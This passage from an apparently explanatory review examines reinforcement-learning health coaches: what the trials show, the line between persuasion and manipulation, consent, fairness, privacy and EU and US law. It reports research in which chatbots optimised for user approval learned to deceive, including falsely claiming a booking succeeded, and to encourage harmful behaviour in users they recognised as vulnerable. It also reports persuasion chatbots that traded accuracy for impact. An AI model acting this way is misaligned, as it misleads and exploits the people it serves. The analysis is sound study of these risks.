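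The app uses RL to choose its notifications. The trial's protocol, *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024), explains that the app uses data such as location, calendar entries and recent activity to work out what is making exercise difficult. It then sends a notification, checks whether the person acts on it and adapts later messages.

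The trial was designed to show that the app was not much worse than the coaches. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the app if the data ruled out a shortfall of more than 15 percentage points. The data ruled out a shortfall of more than 8.2 points, so the app passed. But 15 points is a wide margin when only 32% of the coached group succeeded, because an app that helped little more than half as many people could also have passed.

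People could meet the goal in several ways, and the review *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* reports the results separately. In the app group, 16.9% lost at least 5% of their weight, compared with 20.0% in the coached group. In both groups, 26.9% of those with prediabetes-range readings at the start lowered their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, by at least 0.2 percentage points. That is a small change, and some people would probably have achieved it without a programme. The trial can't show how many, because every participant was referred to one.

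The app's clear advantage was that more people started it after referral, 93% compared with 83% for the coaches. Assuming that everyone who met the goal had started their programme, 34% of those who started with the app met it, compared with 39% of those who started with the coaches. The app may therefore have been easier to take up but slightly less effective for those who used it. The success rate among everyone referred is more useful to a health service that has to help all of them.

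None of this isolates the effect of learning, because the app group also got a digital scale, activity tracking, lessons and competitions, any of which could have produced the result. In *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026) asked 128 of the users what had helped them. Half agreed that the scale had helped, but only 29% agreed that the notifications had, and slightly more than that disagreed. Users may be wrong about this, since someone who goes for a walk after a notification might credit the step counter. But Lalani and colleagues also call the contribution of AI-driven personalisation uncertain.

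In the same analysis, the odds of meeting the goal were 2.6 times as high for people who opened the app on more than 175 days as for those who opened it on fewer than 50. This could mean that the app works better the more people use it, but it could equally mean that people who are losing weight enjoy checking their progress. Notifications can also work without the person opening the app, so how often people opened it is a poor measure of how much the notifications affected their behaviour.

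### Weight loss and pain care

In weight loss and pain care, some researchers use learning algorithms to decide how much human help each person gets. The review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Obesity Risk Prediction and Management* points out that trained coaches are scarce and expensive. An algorithm might direct their time to the people who need it most.

*Automated Messaging Delivered Alongside Behavioral Treatment for Weight Loss* describes a trial called Project ReLearn. Participants attend weekly group sessions for a month. Each week for the next 11 months, an algorithm assigns each of them a small video group, a 12-minute call or an automated message. The comparison group attends standard group sessions for the whole year. The team had apparently not published weight results by early December 2026.

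*Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* sets out a trial for 320 American veterans with chronic back pain. An RL system adjusts the type and amount of therapy to each patient's progress, measured partly by daily step counts. The comparison group gets ten standard telephone sessions. The aim is equally good results with less of the therapists' time.

Such a result would be valuable, but it would not show that the algorithm chose well. If many patients need only a few sessions, shortening therapy at random might work just as well. The right comparison would be a group that gets the same average amount of human contact, assigned without a learning algorithm.

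The review *AI Applications for Chronic Condition Self-Management* describes an RL system that recommended activities to ten people with chronic back pain, based on their own past behaviour. They walked 4.9 minutes a day more after its recommendations, but their pain did not improve. Walking can therefore be a misleading reward for an agent that treats pain, because it can increase without any improvement in pain.

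### The ladder of evidence

Zhao arranges the evidence for RL in health care as a ladder with six rungs:

1. **Formulation:** do the state, actions and reward make clinical sense?
2. **Identification:** can the available records support a fair comparison of actions?
3. **Estimation:** does the new policy look better than simple alternatives on those records?
4. **Stress testing:** does it still look better for particular groups of people, or when conditions change?
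5. **Prospective evaluation:** does it help when people use it?
6. **Lifecycle monitoring:** does it go on helping after launch?

A randomised trial belongs on the fifth rung, but it does not replace the lower ones. In StayWell, a simulation could have shown the researchers that 60 days of mood ratings were too few to fit a separate model for each person, and they acknowledge that such simulations should come before a trial. PEARL's designers did more of the lower-rung work. They compared several algorithms in a pilot, and before using each week's model, they checked it on data it had not learned from.

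Zhao also asks researchers to report the probabilities of random choices as part of the policy. Another team can't reproduce PEARL's agent, for example, without knowing whether a quarter or three-quarters of the notifications were random.

The published trials offer little evidence for the sixth rung. Both a learning agent and its users' lives change after launch. In the 2017 diabetes pilot, the algorithm's estimates changed abruptly around the time of severe weather, when patients behaved in ways that were absent from its earlier data. Sweetch's manufacturer updated the app during the trial, so the result covers several versions, and a health service that buys the app today may get a different one. Zhao recommends monitoring which actions an agent takes and how different groups of people fare, and reviewing or withdrawing the policy if these change substantially.

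The table compares the main trials and gives the best available estimate of what learning added in each.

| Trial | People analysed | Comparison | Main outcome | Duration | Effect of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yom-Tov and colleagues | 27 | Weekly reminder; earlier period with a fixed rule | Walking time | 26 weeks | Walking rose only under the learned policy, which always came after the rule |
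| REINFORCE | 60 | No messages | Doses taken | 6 months | Not measured |
| DIAMANTE | 168 | Random messages; weekly mood question | Daily steps | 24 weeks | Gain 547 steps larger than with random messages, but the learned group started lower and got more texts |
| StayWell | 1,121 | Random tips; mood questions only | Depression and anxiety | 60 days | Depression fell 0.6 points more than with random tips; not significant |
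| PEARL | 7,711 | Random messages; fixed rule; no messages | Daily steps | 60 days | 147 steps more than random and 135 more than the rule; neither significant |
| Sweetch | 368 | Human coaches | Goal for reducing diabetes risk | 12 months | Not measured |

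## When learned persuasion becomes manipulation

In the 2017 diabetes pilot, the message that was most successful at getting patients to walk told them that they exercised more than the average in a group that did not exist. Many people would object to it even though it worked, and philosophers disagree about what the objection should be.

### Persuasion, coercion, nudging and manipulation

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define persuasion as any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, which the person can weigh and reject. Coercion forcibly restricts the person's options. Nudging leaves the options unchanged but changes how people encounter them, as when a cafeteria manager puts the healthier food at eye level.

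Manipulation is harder to define. In *Manipulation*, Todd (2013) distinguishes it from coercion and rational persuasion, and asks why it seems morally problematic in ways that rational persuasion does not. For Akbulut and colleagues, the difference is that a manipulator deliberately bypasses or weakens the other person's ability to reason.

Philosophers disagree about whether some nudges are manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives the example of a surgeon who tells a patient that 90% of people survive an operation. This is equivalent to saying that 10% die, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when they hear the survival rate. The dispute is over whether a surgeon who chooses the wording for this reason is manipulating the patient.

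### Rival accounts of manipulation

Under one family of definitions, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this would cover subliminal advertising, if that worked, but nothing that a user reads and thinks about. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more loosely as hidden influence, which the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This would include an agent that has learned to make its requests when people are tired, because users see the messages but not the rule behind their timing. It would not include nagging, because people almost always notice it, even though nagging is commonly called manipulative.

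Robert Noggle and others define manipulation as tricking someone into forming a false belief, feeling an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or paying too much attention to something that matters little. The diabetes message clearly fits this definition. But nagging is a problem for this definition too, because it need not trick anyone. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient understands the situation and gives in because refusing would be awkward. Some philosophers therefore count pressure that falls short of coercion as a second form of manipulation.

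Michael Klenk looks at the manipulator's attitude instead. In his account, manipulators choose a method without caring whether it shows the other person a good reason to act. A doctor who says whatever gets patients to take their tablets would be manipulating them even if every word happened to be true.

Klenk's definition comes close to describing a reward-maximising agent. Suppose two coaches send the same true message, that a daily walk lowers blood pressure. The first chose it because it is a good reason to walk, and the second because people who received it walked further. Neither coach manipulates anyone under the trickery definition, but the second may under Klenk's.

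A program has no attitudes, however, so Klenk's test has to apply to the people who build it, just as Fogg attributed a persuasive computer's intent to its designers. If they allow only appeals that give users good reasons, the agent can choose the most effective of these without making the whole system indifferent to reasons. Designers who let the agent use any appeal that works have not taken care to give users good reasons.

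### The argument from optimisation

The worry about learning agents can be set out as an argument:

1. A learning agent comes to prefer whatever actions raise its reward.
2. Some appeals raise the reward by exploiting fear, deference or false belief.
3. Nothing in the reward counts against an appeal for working in this way.
4. So the agent will tend to use such appeals.

The conclusion also requires that the agent can make these appeals and that they work better than the honest alternatives. If a frightening message works well but asking the person to make a plan works better, the agent will send the frightening message only while exploring.

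How reliably an agent selects the messages that raise its reward depends on how well it learns. StayWell's agent chose its tips almost at random, so it can't have learned to manipulate anyone. A better algorithm with more data would select those messages more reliably. But even an agent that explores at random will try every message on its list, including any manipulative ones.

The premise that penalties are missing is true of most of the systems in the trials. Even Oralytics, which penalized its agent for sending too many prompts, had no penalty for the content of the prompts.

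Liu and colleagues trained an agent to persuade simulated listeners but never asked the listeners whether they felt pressured. They suggest adding such a question to penalise manipulative pressure. Their simulation already penalised pressure indirectly, because the listeners were instructed to resist more when pushed. This may be why the trained agent opened about 80% of its conversations with a question about the listener's concerns. But this penalty applies only to pressure that listeners notice, and they would not resist a false claim that they believed.

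### Templates and free writing

Sam's templates leave little room for manipulation. Sam also asks follow-up questions that prompt users to think about each appeal, which engages their reasoning rather than bypassing it.

The list can still include a doubtful claim. The consensus template tells users that people like them would recommend the activity, whatever it is. Since smokers do not always believe that exercise helps people quit, the agent may have told some users about a consensus that does not exist. If the claim had made them try harder, the agent would have learned to repeat it. But the researchers could find and remove such a claim by reading a few templates.

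A language model that writes freely has much more room to manipulate people. Vonschallen and colleagues point out that designers cannot fully predict what such an agent will write and can only guide it through its training, its instructions and the information it receives. If training rewards only the result, made-up stories that work, like the one about the boy in Syria in the charity conversations, will become more common.

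### Training a chatbot to please its users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model that writes freely learns from its users' approval. They trained a small language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. After each round of conversations, training made highly rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the next round used the updated model.

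The original model had been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all the tests, but within a few rounds it learned to do whatever earned approval. Some simulated users wanted to take drugs or steal and rated supportive replies highly, so the model began to encourage them. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. When a booking tool failed, it told users the booking had succeeded.

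In the simulated therapy chats, the researchers then made only 2% of users reward harmful replies. Background notes included hints that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in them but gave everyone else suitable advice. The result held even when the notes did not describe these users as gullible.

Averages can hide such targeting. Suppose an honest appeal earns a reward of 0.30 from everybody, and a manipulative one earns 0.80 from 2% of users and −0.20 from the rest. An agent that treats everyone alike will not adopt the manipulative appeal, because its average reward is −0.18. An agent that can recognise the 2% will use it on them, but its overall average will rise only from 0.30 to 0.31. A coaching agent can find the people it can exploit using the same state information it uses to tailor its messages.

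The usual safeguards did not solve the problem. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour barely helped in the therapy chats, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and started talking people out of booking. Public tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A coach's stated concern for its users is therefore poor evidence that its advice helps them.

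Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, and designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. They describe one set-up, in which users ask for advice about harmful actions, as unrealistic. Their results show what training can do if some people rate bad behaviour highly, but not how many people do.

Most of the health agents in the trials also have a different reward. PEARL's agent was rewarded for steps, so it would gain nothing by encouraging someone to stay in bed. StayWell's agent comes closer because it tried to raise people's mood ratings, but it could choose only among tips that people had written. The danger is greatest for a coach that writes its own messages and learns from what users report, because it can improve the reports without improving the behaviour.

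### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Kobi Hackenburg's group has studied persuasion with real people, mostly on political questions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk to language models that tried to change their opinion on an issue.

One of their methods resembles a learning persuasion agent. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. The table compares the effect of this method with those of other changes, in percentage points.

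| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model picks each reply | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| The model imitates successful conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| The model gets an instruction to use made-up information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o replaces an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Using the reward model, which did not measure truth, made the chatbot more persuasive but slightly less truthful. The falsehoods were probably not what persuaded people, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and the models that made the most claims tended to get more of them wrong. The most persuasive combinations of model and method made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of about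 6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

These chatbots apparently became more persuasive by saying a great deal, and much of what they said was false because nothing in the method rewarded accuracy. The premise that agents gain by exploiting false beliefs therefore needs revising. The chatbots' behaviour fits Klenk's account of manipulation as indifference better than it fits deliberate trickery.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. When more of a persuader's claims were false, people were hardly any more likely to feel that the persuader had lied or made things up. A health coach that learns only from users' reactions will therefore get almost no signal that it has told them something false, so its designers need a separate way to check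 its facts.

### From politics to health

A method that changes opinions may not change behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. Instructing the chatbots to give information about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and building up from small commitments raised it by 20.6. These two methods closely resemble Sam's action planning and commitment, and neither depends on making many factual claims. An agent rewarded for changing behaviour may therefore gain less from giving people many doubtful facts than one rewarded for changing opinions.

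The effect on petition signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Many users of health coaches similarly already want to change. But signing a petition takes a minute, and the researchers say studies still need to test harder behaviours, such as dieting and vaccination.

Effects also fade. Hackenburg's group recontacted people from the 2026 comparison of chatbots with human experts five to ten months after the conversations. The chatbots' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the same research, chatbots also raised donations to charity, but about four and a half months later they had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

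Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments on health, finance and public policy with 10,101 people from the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In the health task, people chose between two invented food supplements after either reading reviews on cards or talking to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one of the supplements.

The model was less effective in health than in the other two areas. When instructed to use manipulative tactics, it reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, and more than it did when given only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. But neither version significantly changed how many people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement or asked to consult a health adviser.

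This is some evidence that manipulative tactics can change people's minds about health, but it does not show which ones, because the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations. In those conversations, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change, while disparaging other people and making users doubt their surroundings were associated with more. These are only correlations. For example, a model may resort to fear when someone is already resisting.

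### Replies to the argument

People who use a coach to quit smoking have usually asked for help with a goal of their own. In research by Albers, the need smokers mentioned most often was support that felt useful, for instance because it motivated or encouraged them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into sticking to her decision seems to support her autonomy more than undermine it.

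Even so, it would be better if the friend could help her without manipulation. On this view, manipulation is wrong "pro tanto", meaning that there is always a reason against it, but stronger reasons can outweigh it. A smoker's wish to quit can justify a manipulative message only if honest messages don't work nearly as well, and designers can test whether they do. A person who signs up to quit also hasn't agreed to every method of persuasion, such as false statements about what experts think.

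Human clinicians persuade people too, but that doesn't excuse software that intimidates patients, because a clinician who intimidates them is also doing something wrong. Clinicians can't avoid choosing their words, since a surgeon, for example, has to mention either survival or death first. The Encyclopedia compares such unavoidable influence to bumping into other passengers on a crowded train, which doesn't entitle anyone to push a rival out just before the doors close.

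Software also differs from clinicians in how much it can write, how quickly it replies and how easily it can be supervised. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots were more persuasive than elite debaters and professional fundraisers. The chatbots' replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Limiting a chatbot to human length and speed made it as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it, and a health service could impose the same limit. Software is easier to supervise in one way, because it can keep a record of every message, while nobody can check a nurse's tone of voice afterwards.

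The strongest reply may be that refusing to use effective messages helps fewer people, when smoking alone kills more than 8 million a year. But the loss from giving up a manipulative message is only the difference between its effect and that of the best acceptable one. If the manipulative message would get 12 in 100 smokers to quit and the best honest one 11, the loss is 1 in 100, not 12. The differences measured so far suggest that the loss will often be small. In the petition study, for instance, all eight strategies raised signing by at least 16 points, and the best outperformed the worst by 7.5.

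In a programme with 100,000 smokers, one in 100 is still 1,000 people, and someone could reasonably think that this benefit justifies a slightly misleading message. But users who discover that a coach has misled them may stop believing the true things it tells them, and the trials did not measure this loss of trust.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a language model tells a smoker that nine out of ten lung specialists recommend keeping a diary. No survey has found this, but the smoker keeps the diary and finds it useful. Despite the good result, this is manipulation by each of the main definitions, because the smoker has a false belief, can't easily see how the model produced the claim, and got it from a system whose designers didn't make sure it was true. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome, although the law mainly covers harm in the outcome.

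Designers can prevent such cases by letting the model use only claims from a checked list. In the diabetes pilot, they could have compared each patient with a real average and sent the message only when it was true. But the patients who exercised least would then never have received the most successful message.

It is harder to judge whether a frightening message that gets patients to take their pills is manipulative. The Encyclopedia notes that graphic warnings about smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when they teach people nothing new. Under the trickery definition, a message is manipulative if the fear it causes is out of proportion to the danger. Suppose that missing tablets raises a patient's risk of a heart attack over ten years from 10% to 12%. A message could say that the risk rises by a fifth, or that two more people in every hundred will have a heart attack. Both are true,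 but the first will probably frighten people more. An agent that can choose between them will keep whichever leads patients to take more tablets, even if it leaves them more afraid than they should be. Giving both figures would remove most of the problem.

The reward doesn't always lead the algorithm to use fear. In REINFORCE, for example, the algorithm moved from messages about harm towards messages about benefits. But a reward based on doses would count patients as successes even if they took every tablet out of anxiety that kept them awake.

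A coach that learns when a user is feeling low might suggest a short walk instead of a run. It might also learn that lonely or exhausted people rarely refuse, and save its most demanding requests for their worst evenings. Both rules could raise the reward, and average results would not show which one the coach had learned. Joel Rudinow's early definition of manipulation includes playing on a person's weakness, with or without deception. A practical test is whether users would object if the coach explained its rule to them. Most would object to a coach that waits until they are too tired to say no, but few would object to one that suggests a walk instead of a run on bad days.

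Mood was not part of Sam's state, so Sam could do neither. Vonschallen and colleagues suggest limiting what an agent knows to reduce the risk of manipulation, but a coach that doesn't know a user's mood can't be considerate about it either. Designers could instead let the agent respond to a low mood by making a request smaller or cancelling it, but never by making it larger or changing the appeal. They can enforce this by removing the prohibited actions from the agent's list whenever the user reports feeling low.

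## Consent, fairness and law

Honest messages alone don't make a coaching agent acceptable. The agent still experiments on its users, and it may store facts about them that they would not want an insurer to see.

### Consent to a policy that will change

PEARL participants gave informed consent, but nobody could have told them which messages they would get. The agent's model changed every week based on what other participants did after their notifications, so people who joined in June got a different policy from the one used in February.

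People can still consent to the procedure. Patients in drug trials accept random assignment without knowing which treatment they will receive, and PEARL's participants joined without knowing which of its four groups they would be in. A useful explanation would cover what the agent tries to increase, which of a person's data it uses, roughly how many messages are chosen at random, whether the person's responses affect what others receive, and how to stop.

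Someone who has agreed to use such an agent doesn't need to consent again each time the model retrains. But the original agreement doesn't cover a new reward, a new source of data, or the replacement of checked messages with text from a language model. PEARL's ethics board applied a similar distinction. Lee and colleagues needed its approval to change the study's design, except to remove an immediate hazard, but the weekly updates were presumably part of the design it had approved.

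Leaving is also more complicated when users share a model. PEARL's participants could turn off notifications, but a person's earlier records keep affecting other people's messages until the developers delete those records and retrain the model.

### Whether disclosure weakens a strategy

Experiments with default options suggest that a persuasive strategy can still work once users know about it. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records which treatments someone would want if too ill to decide. The form had one option already selected, which influenced people's choices. The influence persisted even when the researchers told people about it and let them revise their answers.

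*Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment that set a default contribution to reducing carbon emissions. Telling participants about the default's likely influence, its purpose or both did not significantly change its effect.

These results may not carry over to Sam's appeals. Accepting a default saves effort even after an explanation, but an appeal to experts has to convince people. A smoker may find it less convincing after learning that Sam chose it because it had worked on people with similar answers. Asking for an if-then plan is probably safer to disclose, since a plan can remind people to act whatever the reason for suggesting it. The main trials of learning agents did not test the effects of disclosure, but developers could easily do so by showing the explanation to a random half of users.

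### Who pays for exploration

When an agent explores, one person may get a worse message so that others can get better ones. Gazi and colleagues warn that exploration can harm people, burden them or make them quit the program, for example by deleting the app.

Exploration does little harm when an agent is choosing daily walking notifications. If PEARL's agent made a quarter of its choices at random, and each of its other choices added 300 steps, exploration reduced each user's total by about 4,500 steps over 60 days, or roughly 45 minutes of walking. A badly chosen message could do more harm to a smoker who is trying to quit.

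Designers can reduce the risk by limiting what the agent may try. Behavioural experts had written or checked every message in PEARL's library, and the agent sent only one a day, which users could dismiss. These limits prevented the agent from inventing dangerous advice or sending many notifications a day as it explored.

A minimum probability of sending a message keeps an agent learning, but it also means that people receive extra messages. With the 10% minimum in HeartSteps, a person who gained nothing from suggestions could still expect up to 45 suggestions over 450 decisions. The designers could lower the minimum for people who have stopped responding, but the agent would then take longer to detect whether suggestions had begun to help them.

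Zhao warns that limits on averages may not prevent rare but severe harm. For example, a limit of one prompt a day, averaged across people, allows an agent to send 20 to one person and none to 19 others.

Fairness also depends on who benefits from the exploration. Sam's users got learned appeals in the later sessions, so they could benefit from their own data. If a company explores on users of its free version and gives the resulting policy only to paying customers, the free users bear the burden of exploration without benefiting from the result.

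### A policy for the average user

Of the 7,711 people in PEARL's analysis, 86% were women. All were between 22 and 60, lived in the United States and already owned a Fitbit. A policy learned from this group may suit other people less well.

An agent that ignores gender will send everyone the message with the higher average effect. Suppose one message adds 300 steps a day for women and none for men, while another adds 100 for women and 500 for men. In a group that is 86% women, the averages are 258 and 156 steps, so the agent will send everyone the first message and the men will gain nothing. With equal numbers of men and women, the averages are 150 and 300, so it will send everyone the second.

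PEARL's agent received users' gender as an input, so it could have learned different rules for men and women. But the reinforcement-learning group in the analysis contained 1,733 women and only 260 other people. If individual responses vary as much among the others as among the women, an estimate for the others is about 2.6 times as uncertain.

The agent had no records from people without a Fitbit. Lee and colleagues point out that their participants could afford a wearable, knew how to use it and were probably more motivated than the general public. Simulated users may not make up for the missing data because, as Albers and colleagues warn, language models may represent poorer people and racial minorities less well.

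Developers can check results separately for each group, but Zhao cautions that finding equal benefit in noisy data is not evidence that the groups benefit equally. Unequal treatment can also reinforce itself, because a group that gets less help improves less, and the records then seem to justify giving it less.

An agent can send a good notification to every user, so helping one doesn't deprive another. But a human coach's time is limited, and an agent that allocates it to maximise improvement will give it to the people whose behaviour is easiest to change.

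### Sharing a human coach's time

Albers uses Alice, Bob and Charlie, who are trying to quit smoking with a virtual coach, to illustrate the problem of deciding who gets human feedback. The service has 166 users, and a human coach has time to write to about 58 of them a day. Alice would benefit most from a message but is already doing well. Bob is struggling but does not want human feedback. Charlie wants it, but it would probably distract him.

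*Psychological, economic, and ethical factors in human feedback* (2025) reports the study behind this example, in which 679 daily smokers and vapers had up to five sessions with a coach called Kai, which closely resembled Sam. Between sessions, each person had a 20% chance of receiving a message from one of two psychology students.

A feedback message had little effect on how hard people tried at their next activity. People who had received one at any earlier point reported 0.25 standard deviations more effort than those who had not, but this comparison did not adjust for session number. About 20% of people had received feedback by session two and about 59% by session five, so anything else that raised effort in later sessions would look like an effect of feedback.

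The researchers used these data to build an MDP with 12 states, based on how important people thought it was to prepare for quitting, how confident they felt and how much they would appreciate human feedback. The agent decides whether to send feedback. Its reward is the person's reported effort, rescaled to 0 to 1, minus a penalty for each message. A higher penalty limits feedback to the states where it adds most to future effort. At a penalty of 0.07, about 35% of people get feedback after each session, which matches the coach's 58 messages for 166 users.

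In simulations, average effort eventually reached 6.97 out of 10 when the coach always sent feedback, compared with 6.32 when it never did. About half of the messages made little difference.

The agent favoured people who wanted feedback and were already doing well. To find out whether smokers and vapers would share the coach's time the same way, the researchers asked 449 participants to divide 100 points among several ethical principles, grouped here into five.

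| Principle | Who gets feedback first | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | People whose effort it would raise most | 31% |
| Need | People who would make the least effort without it | 25% |
| Equal treatment | People who have waited longest since their last message | 22% |
| Personal priority | For example, younger people or those with more value to society | 13% |
| Autonomy | People who would appreciate it most | 9% |

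These weights can determine the choice between the three users. If all three have waited equally long and have the same personal priority, they differ only in benefit, need and autonomy. The next table gives each user an invented score from 0 to 1 for each of these factors.

| User | Benefit | Need | Autonomy | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.38 |
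| Charlie | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.19 |

Alice's total, for example, is 0.31 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.35. An agent that scores only benefit would choose Alice, and one that scores only autonomy would choose Charlie. With the participants' weights, the message goes to Bob, who doesn't want it. A service could avoid this by letting people opt out before it applies any weights. The coach would then message Alice.

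The principles also conflicted in the simulations. When the agent considered only benefit, about 80% of the feedback went to the people who would gain most from it, but this fell to about 50% when the agent also considered autonomy. When it prioritised need, it sent less feedback to people who wanted it or would gain much from it, because people who were struggling tended to benefit less from feedback and not to want it.

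The result also depends on how researchers measure each principle. "Need" here means low expected effort on preparatory activities, so a healthy 25-year-old who skips them could rank as needier than a smoker with lung disease who does them. When the researchers based the reward on people's stated likelihood of returning instead of their effort, the agent sent feedback in fewer and different states. Albers suggests that a multidisciplinary team could choose the weights after seeing the allocations that different weights produce.

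### Privacy

The two students could see what participants had written about themselves and their activities, and facts such as how often they smoked, but not their names. The consent form explained this, but during the sessions Kai mentioned only the descriptions of activities, so some participants may not have realised what else the students could see. The researchers suggest letting users see these data and decide what to share. Users might then share very little, though, and the students already found it harder to write feedback for people who had told them little.

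Data that help a coach can also help advertisers and insurers. If a coach has learned that someone feels low on Sunday evenings and responds to warnings, an advertiser could use this to choose when and how to approach that person. An insurer could use missed tablets or failed attempts to quit to estimate someone's risk.

In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered BetterHelp, an online counselling company, to pay $7.8 million over allegations that it had shared users' health data with Facebook and others for advertising after promising to keep the data private. When Google bought Fitbit, it made a ten-year commitment to the European Commission not to use Europeans' Fitbit health data for its advertising. That commitment does not cover PEARL's participants, who all lived in the United States.

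The simplest protection is to collect less. A finished version of Sam, for example, would have no need to store the user's mood.

### What the law covers

The table shows how the main rules would apply if companies offered these systems to the public. The third system is a coach that uses a language model to write freely. According to *AI-Enabled Personalized Smoking Cessation Intervention With the Aipaca Chatbot* (2025), many chatbots for quitting smoking now use generative AI.

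| Rule | Sam | PEARL | Free-writing coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | Applies, but a breach is unlikely | Applies, but a breach is unlikely | Applies, and a breach is possible |
| EU duty to tell users they are dealing with AI | Applies | Probably doesn't apply, as users don't converse with it | Applies |
| EU medical-device rules | Apply if the maker presents it as a treatment | Don't apply to general fitness | Depend on its stated purpose |
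| US medical-device rules | The regulator is unlikely to enforce them | Don't apply to general fitness | Depend on its stated purpose |
| US state laws on AI therapy | Unlikely to apply | Don't apply | Apply if it acts as a therapist |

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even when there is no intention to manipulate. This matters for learning agents because they may find manipulative tactics that their designers never considered.

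The prohibition requires significant harm, so it does not cover most attempts to improve people's health. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) discuss a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. Quitting may cause discomfort, but the Commission does not count this as significant harm because the long-term benefits outweigh it. ICT&health's *First EU AI Act guidelines* likewise concludes that systems may influence people's behaviour if health is the primary goal. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, as Radel-Cormann (2025) notes in *Prohibited AI practices*, so a court could take a stricter view.

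The false comparison in the diabetes pilot would probably not breach this ban because, although it deceived patients, it got them to walk more. A company that sent such a message might still break EU consumer law, which prohibits misleading commercial practices. A coach that writes its own messages and encouraged someone to take drugs, as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did with simulated users, would come much closer to breaching the ban. The Act also bans AI that harmfully exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. This second ban doesn't list tiredness, so it may not cover a coach that saves its hardest requests for exhausted users.

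The Act's preamble adds that these bans should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychotherapy or rehabilitation, that follows medical standards and has the patient's consent. A wellness app outside medical care can't rely on this.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amendments kept 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duty to disclose chatbots. An AI coach must therefore tell users that it is an AI system, but this duty does not require it to reveal which persuasive strategy it is using. The amendments also allow developers to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, even in systems that are not high-risk. A developer could use this provision to check whether a pooled policy works worse for an ethnic minority, since the check requires knowing which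 users belong to that minority.

Whether EU medical-device rules apply to software depends on the purpose its manufacturer states. Software intended to prevent or treat a disease counts as a medical device, while software for general well-being does not. An app that encourages walking is exempt, but the same app sold as a way to prevent diabetes probably is not. If a device's AI needs an outside assessment, the AI Act classes it as high-risk and adds duties such as risk management and human oversight. The 2026 amendments postponed these duties for medical devices by a year, to August 2028. A high-risk system may keep learning without a new assessment if its provider specified the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them.

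In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes software from its device rules if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with preventing or treating a disease. PEARL fits this description. Under its policy on device software, the Food and Drug Administration does not intend to enforce those rules for software that gives motivational guidance to smokers trying to quit, as Sam does. Neither exemption clearly covers a coach that also answers questions about chest pain or medication.

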